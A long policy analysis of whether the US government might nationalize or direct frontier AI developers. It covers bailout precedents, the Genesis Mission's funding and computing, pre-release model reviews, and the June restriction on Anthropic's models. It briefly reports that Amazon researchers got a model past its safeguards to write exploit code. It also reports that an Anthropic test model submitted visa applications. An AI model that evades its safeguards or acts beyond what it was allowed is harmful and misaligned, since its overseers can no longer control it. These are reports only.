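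A majority stake in General Motors let the US government run the company, but it mostly chose not to. The White House had already made the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign in March 2009, when the government was only a lender. After GM's bankruptcy that summer, the government held 61 percent of the new company in return for about $50 billion of aid. President Obama then promised that the government would vote only on the most fundamental decisions, and he left the design of cars to the managers. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion.

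Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, went into conservatorship in September 2008. Its regulator took over the powers of its shareholders, directors and managers, while private investors kept their shares. Less than six weeks earlier, Congress had strengthened the regulator's power to do this. The Treasury also received warrants for 79.9 percent of the ordinary shares at almost no cost. Officials called the conservatorship temporary, but it was still in place 17 years later.

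A president could not simply repeat these rescues for an AI developer. Conservatorship depends on special laws for banks and housing finance, and AI has no equivalent. In 2010 Congress barred the Fed from designing an emergency loan for one failing company, as the Fed had done for AIG. A rescue would probably need either a new law or money that Congress had already approved for something else, which is how the administration paid for its Intel shares. A bill that let a regulator put an AI developer into conservatorship would therefore be an important sign, even if every developer was solvent at the time.

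### What distress would have to look like

In August 2026 Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed that the United States turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories if they failed in the market. They argue that frontier models lose their value within months and that rivals give away similar ones, so the companies may never earn back what they spend, even if the public finds their products useful. They would split each company into a research arm overseen by Congress and data centres run like public utilities. Staff would receive civil-service pay. The laboratories would work on useful applications and abandon the pursuit of AGI, so the plan would nationalize the companies without creating a government AGI project. It might drive away the researchers who make the companies worth saving, and Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave.

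The autumn fall in AI share prices did not bring such a failure close. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its November listing. They opened at $111.50 (CNA, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, 2026) and closed at $81.91 on November 24 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). The fall hurt the buyers, but Anthropic kept the money it had raised. Before the listing it had $131 billion on hand, and in the first half of the year it took in more cash than it spent (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

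The companies' computing commitments are a bigger risk than their share prices. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash that Mowshowitz counted. OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments in July, about 13 times its annualized revenue in the autumn. The payments are spread over years and suppliers might renegotiate some of them, but a developer that could no longer raise money would eventually be unable to pay.

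A government rescue would be plausible only if a developer had missed payments, failed to find new investors, and attracted no acceptable private buyer even at a low price. The last condition is hard to meet, because Microsoft or Amazon would probably pay something for OpenAI's models and staff, and the government would find it easier to relax antitrust rules for such a sale than to buy the company itself. But if the only serious bidder were foreign, officials could block the sale on security grounds and would then have a reason to step in.

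The government would also need a reason to care about the failure. The military might depend on the developer's models and have no good replacement, or the developer's unpaid bills might threaten the lenders that financed the data centres, much as AIG's failure threatened the banks it had insured. In the second case, the government might rescue the lenders and let the developer go bankrupt, so a large AI bailout could happen without the state owning any part of a laboratory.

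Officials would also have to act fast, because researchers could leave within weeks. Loans with conditions on research or management would be a stronger sign of nationalization than a falling share price, as the GM case suggests. A payment for shares could also be a disguised rescue. Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions a year "a bailout in a blazer". This criticism applies if the government pays for the stake, but applies less to Altman's plan, under which companies would give the shares away.

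### Sharing wealth or directing companies

Supporters of public stakes argue that if AI makes a few companies enormously rich while taking away other people's jobs, shares would give everyone part of the gain without officials having to manage anything. Alaska's oil fund already works roughly this way, and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. A fund that held non-voting shares, run by managers who could not discuss research with the companies, would spread the gain while giving politicians very little to direct.

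The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, thinks government stakes would not stay harmless. It expects companies to use their government connection to win contracts and to seek rules that keep out competitors, and it expects private directors to defer to officials for fear of retaliation. Its evidence is strongest for the Sanders bill. Representatives of one commission would sit on the boards of competing companies, and the bill's ban on coordinating the companies' conduct would be hard to enforce because the representatives would all have the same instructions. Granite City is a real case of a government using shareholder rights to direct production. Intel is a weaker example because Trump pressured its chief executive before the government took its stake.

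A stake could also reduce the state's control. Even 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026), which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. If the government owned part of Anthropic, another shutdown like the one in June would cost the Treasury money, so officials might hesitate to order it or might prefer to shut down a competitor in which the government owned nothing. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the same conflict between owning companies and regulating them.

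The wealth-sharing view is more convincing for the small stakes under discussion in 2026, and the political-direction view is more convincing for the Sanders bill. A deal would move from wealth-sharing to political direction if the government could vote as it liked in electing directors, or could veto releases, training runs or the sale of computing. Another clear sign would be a director who took instructions from officials and was immune from shareholder lawsuits. The choice of owner also matters, because a public fund that had to diversify would eventually sell some of its AI shares, whereas the Pentagon would have little reason to hold shares in OpenAI unless it wanted something besides the dividends.

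## Is the Genesis Mission the start of a government AGI project?

A government that could train its own frontier models would have little need for shares in the companies that train them. The American programme that comes closest to giving the government this ability is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy leads it through its 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons.

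### What the order set up

The mission's stated purpose is to apply AI to scientific discovery, and the department hopes to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), does not mention AGI, though it calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which it credits as a foundation of the department and its laboratories.

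The department's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. A chemist looking for a better battery material, for example, could train a model on federal data, let an AI agent pick the most promising compounds, and have a robotic laboratory make and test them. The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", large models trained for one field such as chemistry, but also for computers that can support "large-scale model training", which a general frontier model would need too.

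Three officials lead the Genesis Mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the work inside the Department of Energy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is the mission's director. None of them received new power over other agencies' budgets.

The order gave the department 60 days to send Kratsios a list of at least 20 scientific challenges. According to Skinner (2026), the department published 26 in February 2026, including cheaper nuclear power and faster progress on fusion. The January 23 deadline applied to a private submission, so outsiders can't check exactly when the department sent its list. The department also had 90 days to identify available computing, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 240 to review robotic laboratories.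 The order did not require it to publish the results of these three tasks.

The most demanding deadline was August 21, 2026, by which the department was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. The Department of Energy's web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025), last updated in September, still described the platform as being built. The deadline was worded so loosely that the department could have met it with most of the platform unfinished. The department's first annual report was due on November 24, but the order requires the department to submit it only to the president.

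### What the $5 billion covers

In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. In October the department added 12 larger projects and six smaller ones, and put the first-year total at 297.

The awards are modest. The department gave out $320 million to develop the platform, more than $250 million for the July projects and $159 million for the 12 larger projects in October. If these rounds don't overlap, they total about $730 million, some of it paid over several years. The largest July award, for AI in nuclear energy, is $60 million over three years.

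The much larger figure of $5 billion comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). It covers commitments from more than 15 agencies, which will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The White House did not say over how many years. Skinner describes the 278 projects as sharing up to $5 billion, but the department's own figure for them is about a twentieth of that. Several agencies gave separate amounts:

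| Agency | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | More than $1.5 billion | Fiscal years 2026 and 2027 |
| National Science Foundation | $583 million | Four years for $400 million of it |
| Department of Energy | More than $250 million | Three years for the largest award |
| NASA | More than $100 million | "The next few years" |

AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics, gives the Pentagon, energy and NASA figures, and Skinner gives the science foundation's. Together they come to about $2.4 billion, roughly half the total. The whole $5 billion could fall in a single year. If the programme ran for four years, like the science foundation's $400 million network of automated laboratories, it would spend $1.25 billion a year.

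Little of this is new money. Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026)).

### The dispute over research funds

The energy department has paid for Genesis mostly out of its ordinary research budget, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress. Congress added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency in 2025. Scientists in other fields have complained that Genesis is taking their funds. Almeida (2026), writing on a company blog, reported that nuclear physics programmes at the laboratories were losing about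 a third of their 2026 budgets, although Congress had kept the department's science funding fairly steady.

Gil disputes this. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis and described his aim as an "Internet of Science".

The department's 2027 budget request supports the complaint, at least as a description of what the department planned next. It would cut the Office of Science, which pays for most of the department's basic research, by $1.1 billion to $7.14 billion, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). It would also give $1.2 billion to a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run Genesis. The total for all the offices under Gil would hardly change, rising from $8.26 billion to $8.38 billion, according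 to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The 2027 plan would clearly move money from general research to AI computing, but this doesn't prove that the 2026 cuts in nuclear physics paid for Genesis.

Moving money around lets the department start without waiting for Congress, which would suit a government in a hurry, but it limits how large the programme can grow. By mid-2026 the House had signalled that it would not fund the $1.2 billion request, and the Senate was still considering it. A stopgap spending law would normally give the new office no money, because such laws continue the previous year's budget, in which the office received nothing.

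### The new supercomputers

The White House asked for the $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at two laboratories, Argonne in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The largest, Argonne's Solstice, is planned to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Another Argonne machine, Equinox, is planned to have 10,000. Oak Ridge's two main additions, Lux and Discovery, use AMD chips, and Discovery is due in 2028.

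When the department announced these machines in October 2025, it described a new kind of partnership in which companies supply hardware and investment, the laboratories host the computers, and both sides share the computing time. Nvidia and Oracle are the partners for the Argonne machines, and AMD is the main partner at Oak Ridge. By contrast, the government bought El Capitan, an older supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with about 44,500 AMD processors, mainly for nuclear weapons work.

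In October 2026, 11 companies also pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits directly to the programme (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google contributed too. The pledges are about three times the department's own first-year awards, but a credit is worth less than cash, because the company can set its own price for the computing and the scientist can spend it only there. In July, Microsoft had offered $60 million, including $40 million of credits to be used over three years, which Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, called "a mere drop in the bucket".

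### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

The best source on what a full national effort would look like is an estimate that the research group Epoch AI published in July 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). Berg and Ho imagined a project that the government starts, using the private sector's pooled AI chips, at a cost equal to the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took at its peak. The Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of GDP, about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and Apollo reached 0.8 percent, about $244 billion.

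They calculated the computing in two ways. In the first, they assumed that the project spent $244 billion a year for three years, that 80 percent of it went on hardware, and that chips improved by 30 percent a year for the same price. A 100-day training run on all those chips would use about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. In the second, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project got most of the AI chips in the United States. By the end of 2027, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a common unit, and a 100-day run would use about 3 × 10^29 operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between the two. It is about 500 times the computing used in the largest training run they knew of in mid-2025 and 10,000 times that used for GPT-4. Training runs would reach this size about two years sooner than on the existing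 trend.

Electricity would be less of an obstacle than it sounds. The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027. Berg and Ho also suggest that the government could use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby plants. This is doubtful because the Act no longer includes a requisition power. Officials could still use it to put the project's orders for turbines and transformers first.

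Other problems could slow such a project down more. A war over Taiwan might persuade the government to start the project, but it would also cut off much of the chip supply. Developers also need to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and these take time however many chips are available. Berg and Ho assumed that a national project would have ample money and political support, and they did not predict or recommend one.

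### Genesis beside the companies and a national project

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, about $740 billion, includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

To compare the chips, assume that a Blackwell does about 2.3 times as much work as an H100. Solstice and Equinox would then be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that Berg and Ho assume, and they expect a training run to use 40 percent of that capacity. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the two Argonne machines could perform:

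250,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 8,640,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 operations

| | Genesis Mission | Comparison | Genesis as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in a year | $5 billion, if all the commitments fell in one year | $740 billion planned by four companies for 2026 | 0.7% |
| Money in a year | $5 billion, as above | $122 billion for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project | 4% |
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 250,000 at Argonne | 27 million in Epoch AI's national project | 0.9% |
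| Largest 100-day training run | 1.7 × 10^27 operations | 2 × 10^29 operations | 0.9% |

The spending comparison overstates Genesis's computing budget, because the $5 billion probably covers several years and includes much besides computing. Even Gil's entire $8.4 billion budget, which also funds particle accelerators, is about 1 percent of what the four companies planned to spend.

The chips look less trivial in absolute terms. In a summary of its research, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The two Argonne machines, once complete, could perform that many in about a month. The government would have enough hardware to train one very large model, if the companies that share the machines agreed and hundreds of scientists gave up their time on them. Genesis is much further from being able to support a frontier developer's whole operation,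 which also needs chips for experiments, failed runs, serving customers and, a few months later, training the next model.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of $244 billion a year for an Apollo-sized project looked enormous at the time, but it is now about a third of what four companies plan to spend in one year. A national project's budget alone would no longer set it apart unless Congress went well beyond Apollo. Its advantage would come from putting chips that now belong to several competing companies under one organisation, which Genesis has not done. Berg and Ho thought that pooling the chips would by itself give the largest project four or five times as much computing and speed up progress by about a year.

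### What an AGI project could reuse

The strongest reason to see Genesis as a possible first step is that an AGI project could take over much of what it is building. The department has large sites with power, security and staff used to running some of the world's biggest computers. It has also begun to bring in private AI infrastructure. In July, AIP's newsletter reported that the department had chosen the contractor Amentum for an AI data centre and energy project at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina.

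Security may be the hardest part for a private developer to copy. The laboratories already handle nuclear secrets, and the order requires the department to vet everyone who uses the platform and to follow classification and supply-chain rules. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument about theft. But tighter security could also exclude some of the people a project needs. In July the House passed a defence bill that would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public parts of every national laboratory. The Senate had not yet acted on it.

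Federal data are a weaker reason to think the Genesis Mission is the start of a government AGI project. The government has decades of results from particle accelerators, telescopes and nuclear tests that no company can match, and these could help a model do science. But developers have trained general models mostly on text and code, which they already have. Access to federal data may matter more as an incentive for companies to work with the laboratories.

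The ties to developers could save a lot of time if the president decided to start an AGI project in a crisis, because officials would not have to begin by working out how a government laboratory and a private developer could share a model. At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed agreements with the department. The order requires the secretary to prepare standard contracts for sharing models and data, and rules on who owns the results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) also said that the programme would help the country "win and stay ahead in the AI race", so its sponsors had competition in mind as well as science.

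### What the programme is doing now

The projects suggest that the Genesis Mission is not the start of a government AGI project, since none of those in the October announcement is meant to build a general model. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), the larger October awards include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures, and tools for running particle accelerators. Another team will design chips that can survive in space. Some of the challenges announced in July are military, such as faster design of nuclear weapon components, but those also use AI for a particular task.

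The department's new term for its work could mislead someone who read only the headlines. It says that the October projects will advance "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", using a term that the White House had adopted in an executive order the previous month. In July the department had called the same kind of work AI, and the new name does not make a fusion simulation a superintelligence project.

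The programme also depends on models that private companies built and still control. The IFP analysis says that companies lead the government in computing, talent and money, and suggests that the department might do better as a coordinator than as a leader. It predicts that many of the challenges will need specially made models because ordinary chatbots won't be enough, but a model that predicts water supplies would not compete with GPT-6. The analysis also notes that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26". Spreading money over 297 projects in dozens of states helps win support in Congress, but it is a poor way to build a single very large system.

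There is little sign of a single chain of command either. Anthropic was among the companies contributing to Genesis in October. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic's products from its own systems, yet it was planning to put more than $1.3 billion into the same programme. A government assembling an AGI project would presumably have decided whether to include Anthropic.

The small budget matters less than these points, because the atomic bomb programme also started with very little money. But the committee that approved that programme's first grant was investigating whether a bomb was possible, whereas Genesis has no instruction to find out whether the government could build AGI.

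Genesis also has an obvious explanation that does not involve AGI. The energy department has bought leading supercomputers for decades, and the Biden administration proposed a similar AI-for-science programme, called FASST, which never got past the planning stage. Presidents of both parties would probably want such a programme even if they were content to leave frontier models to companies permanently. Genesis is therefore weak evidence that the government is starting an AGI project, although it would make one quicker to start if a president wanted to.

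### What would turn it into an AGI project

The clearest sign that Genesis had become an AGI project would be an order to train a general frontier model. The White House would need to change only a few sentences of the existing order, because the platform already has to support large training runs. An instruction to use most of Solstice for one model for several months would be nearly as clear a sign, even if officials described the model as a tool for scientists. In August the department invited applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative, whose name suggests models that anyone can download. If the initiative funded a good general assistant for laboratories, the government would be backing a model but not running an AGI project. It would be running one if the department committed more computing to each new version with the stated aim of matching or passing OpenAI and Anthropic.

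An exclusive claim on developers' people or chips would be as strong a sign. OpenAI can currently give scientists $200 million worth of help and still sell to everyone else, and researchers who work with a laboratory keep their jobs. That would change if an agreement required a developer's best researchers to work only on the government's model, or if the Commerce Department told chip makers to fill the laboratories' orders before those of Google and Microsoft. Either step would begin to pool resources in the way Berg and Ho's national project requires.

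Funding would be a sign of a government AGI project if a large enough amount went to one purpose. A request for $50 billion to build a single training cluster, for example, would be hard to explain as support for science. The $1.2 billion request for seven machines would not be such a sign even if Congress granted it in full, and neither would another few hundred research awards. The White House would probably also need to put one official in charge of the cluster, its budget and its staff, since Kratsios can coordinate other agencies now but cannot make them give up their computers.

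Some advocates want to build on Genesis without turning it into a government AGI project. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay by Benson Pham, calls the mission a scientific platform "by design" and proposes that Congress add a National AGI Consortium. The consortium would speed up permits and power connections, share laboratory computing, and pay for research that no single company would fund. Companies would hold a majority on its board, and Pham would forbid it from developing its own AGI products. Despite its name, the consortium would help private developers reach AGI and leave them in charge of the work. It would become a government-run project only if Congress removed that ban and gave officials the board majority.

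## Does government review of models lead to control of their development?

The Genesis Mission leaves frontier models to the companies that build them. But in June 2026 those companies began waiting for the government's consent before releasing their most capable models. The practice grew out of pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before its developer releases it. Officials who can decide when a model is released may eventually want control over what developers build.

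### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The White House then drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity.

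The Washington Times (2026) reported that the draft order would have let the government preview a powerful model for up to 90 days before its developer gave it to anyone else, while SiliconANGLE (2026) described 90 days as the minimum. Both described participation as voluntary. Trump cancelled the signing on May 21, a few hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had talked the White House out of it, while OpenAI had supported the order.

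On June 2 Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and electronic spying, consults White House and cybersecurity officials and then decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Only cyber ability counts, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but not at hacking would not be covered.

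A developer can ask officials whether the order will cover a model it is still building. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as banks or power companies, which it selects with officials. The order provides no further review before the model's public release.

The order also disclaims any power to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department was still free to restrict a model under its own statute. Developers can't enforce the disclaimer in court, because the order creates no rights against the government.

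Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use it against a company it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies publish a draft rule and answer comments on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find a model's dangers.

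### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The US government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

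At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department's notice, known as an "is informed" letter, was confidential and cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that such users might get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Yet the restriction also covered Canadians and Britons. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported hacking ability gave the fear some factual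 basis, but called a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent". No other agency had reviewed the decision, and the official in charge of export controls told a House hearing that no other agency needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Export law probably does not cover access to a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology, for instance by handing over source code. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or code. The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because foreign laboratories can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. But the same rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable form as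 a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A customer sued on June 23, but the government lifted the restriction a week later, which left the courts little time to settle the question.

The restriction followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including much weaker ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but many outsiders also opposed the restriction. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that more than 30 people from industry and universities asked the administration to lift the restriction, citing international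 competition and the need to patch networks. Spencer Fane puts the number of signatories at more than 80, perhaps because others signed later.

Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for joint research. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria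 for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

Within 18 days, therefore, the government had obtained more from Anthropic than it had asked of any developer in the June order, using a legal theory that was uncertain at best. Officials came closest to shaping development when Anthropic trained the new classifier to meet their objection. But the classifier was a filter around a finished model, and officials did not ask for a different model or choose the next one.

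### The reviews and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's experience suggests that Anthropic's treatment was not just a result of its quarrel with the Pentagon. On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only for a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad release, 12 days after the limited one. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had already taken OpenAI's wait as evidence that the new policy applied to the whole industry.

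The government was not following the procedure in its own order. The benchmark was not due until August 1, so officials probably had no settled test of whether GPT-5.6 was a covered model. They also delayed its public release, although the order provides for no review at that stage.

A White House official said the framework was finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials went over it on August 4 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and the public did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Semafor pointed out that companies that had not attended the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

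Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". In his view, no single step created a licence, but officials now set the standards for a model and decide who gets it early and when the public can have it. He sees the June restriction as an implicit threat to any company that refuses. He also worries about abuse. Officials could, hypothetically, name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats, and nobody outside would know. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered.

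Conner's description seems right for the leading developers. OpenAI behaved like a company that needs a licence, and it had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. The case is weaker for smaller developers, because nobody has shown that the government would stop them from releasing a model without review. A normal licence also protects its holder. A drug company that meets the published standards can expect approval and can sue if unfairly refused, whereas Anthropic lost access to Fable after government testing and without a hearing. This is why Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement the worst version of a licensing regime.

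The Commerce Department runs the reviews. By early October it had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). According to Tech Jack Solutions, the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with those three developers, Microsoft and xAI, but no legal power to delay or block a release. However, another part of the department issues export licences, so a developer that ignores the testers' concerns has reason to expect a letter from the licensing office.

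### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump and the chief executives of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. Microsoft and Amazon apparently did not sign. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that a company could break it without legal penalty.

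The administration has been relying heavily on companies to police themselves. Some officials, including Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, believe that outside audits and reports made directly to company boards can achieve much of what regulation would, because a company that ignored or hid a known danger could face serious trouble under securities law. This approach gives auditors and directors more influence over developers but gives officials very little.

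Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson and the Pentagon's Emil Michael. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

Congress has not given the task force any powers, and Trump did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. Its leaders still have the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate companies that deceive consumers.

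The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started its 120-day term. By about February 12, 2027, it must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities. The members asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

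Michael is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Officials can therefore learn from incident reports about models that developers are still testing, as well as those they are about to release.

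Members of the administration disagree about how much oversight there should be. Curi reports that Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Michael worry that oversight would slow development or that new rules would reduce competition. Kupor wants to avoid rules that would soon be out of date and suggests that several agencies might each regulate part of AI.

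Michael is wary of regulation but has threatened to use export controls on companies that don't cooperate, so it would be a mistake to treat Bessent's side as the one that favours state control. An official can oppose standing rules and still want strong powers over a particular company. Published rules might reduce such powers, because a developer that followed them would have good grounds to contest a sudden order.

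The task force is weak evidence of a coming takeover. Its four leaders all have other full-time jobs, and its main product will be a report. A government about to direct AI research would more likely appoint one person with a budget and a technical staff. The recommendations due in February 2027 will be more informative, particularly if they propose powers over training.

### The shutdown bill

In July 2026, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill on government orders to shut down AI systems. It had not become law by early December. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

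Conner calls this bill and another, the Frontier Act, early attempts to deal with the problem. He thinks the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants any use of it to be public, open to challenge in court, and possibly subject to reversal by Congress. Anthropic made a similar request on the day it lost Fable, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

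A statute like this would make the government's power over releases more secure, because courts would be less likely to reject an order that Congress had clearly authorized. It would also limit that power if officials had to show evidence of a specific danger. Passing it would therefore be only a small step towards nationalization, and might make improvised orders like the one in June less common. Two details to check are whether officials could stop a model that a developer was still training or using only internally, and whether they could attach conditions to lifting an order.

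### How review could lead to control

The argument that review leads to control begins with what officials learn about models, since a government needs that knowledge to direct research sensibly. In 2023, officials knew about unreleased models mainly from what developers chose to tell them. By late 2026, government testers were examining the models directly, and the Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about model architecture and training data.

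Government staff who spend months testing frontier models also learn how developers build them, and Anthropic has promised to have its own engineers work alongside the testers. A large, expert testing office would therefore make a state project easier to start. It would still be far from being a research laboratory, because finding a model's weaknesses takes different skills from organising a training run.

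The third factor is habit. OpenAI changed a launch because officials asked, and each such case makes the next request seem more normal. Cost could then push review earlier in development. If a developer spent billions of dollars on a model and officials refused to allow its release, the company would want to know their objections before training the next one. Officials would also prefer an earlier review, since they would be under less pressure to approve a model that did not yet exist. Consulting officials about planned models could therefore become customary without anyone intending to take over research. The June order already allows developers to consult officials about models under development, though only to find out whether those models will be covered.

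The White House has not published the review framework, which makes it harder for outsiders to rule out that officials have begun to comment on training plans as part of the reviews.

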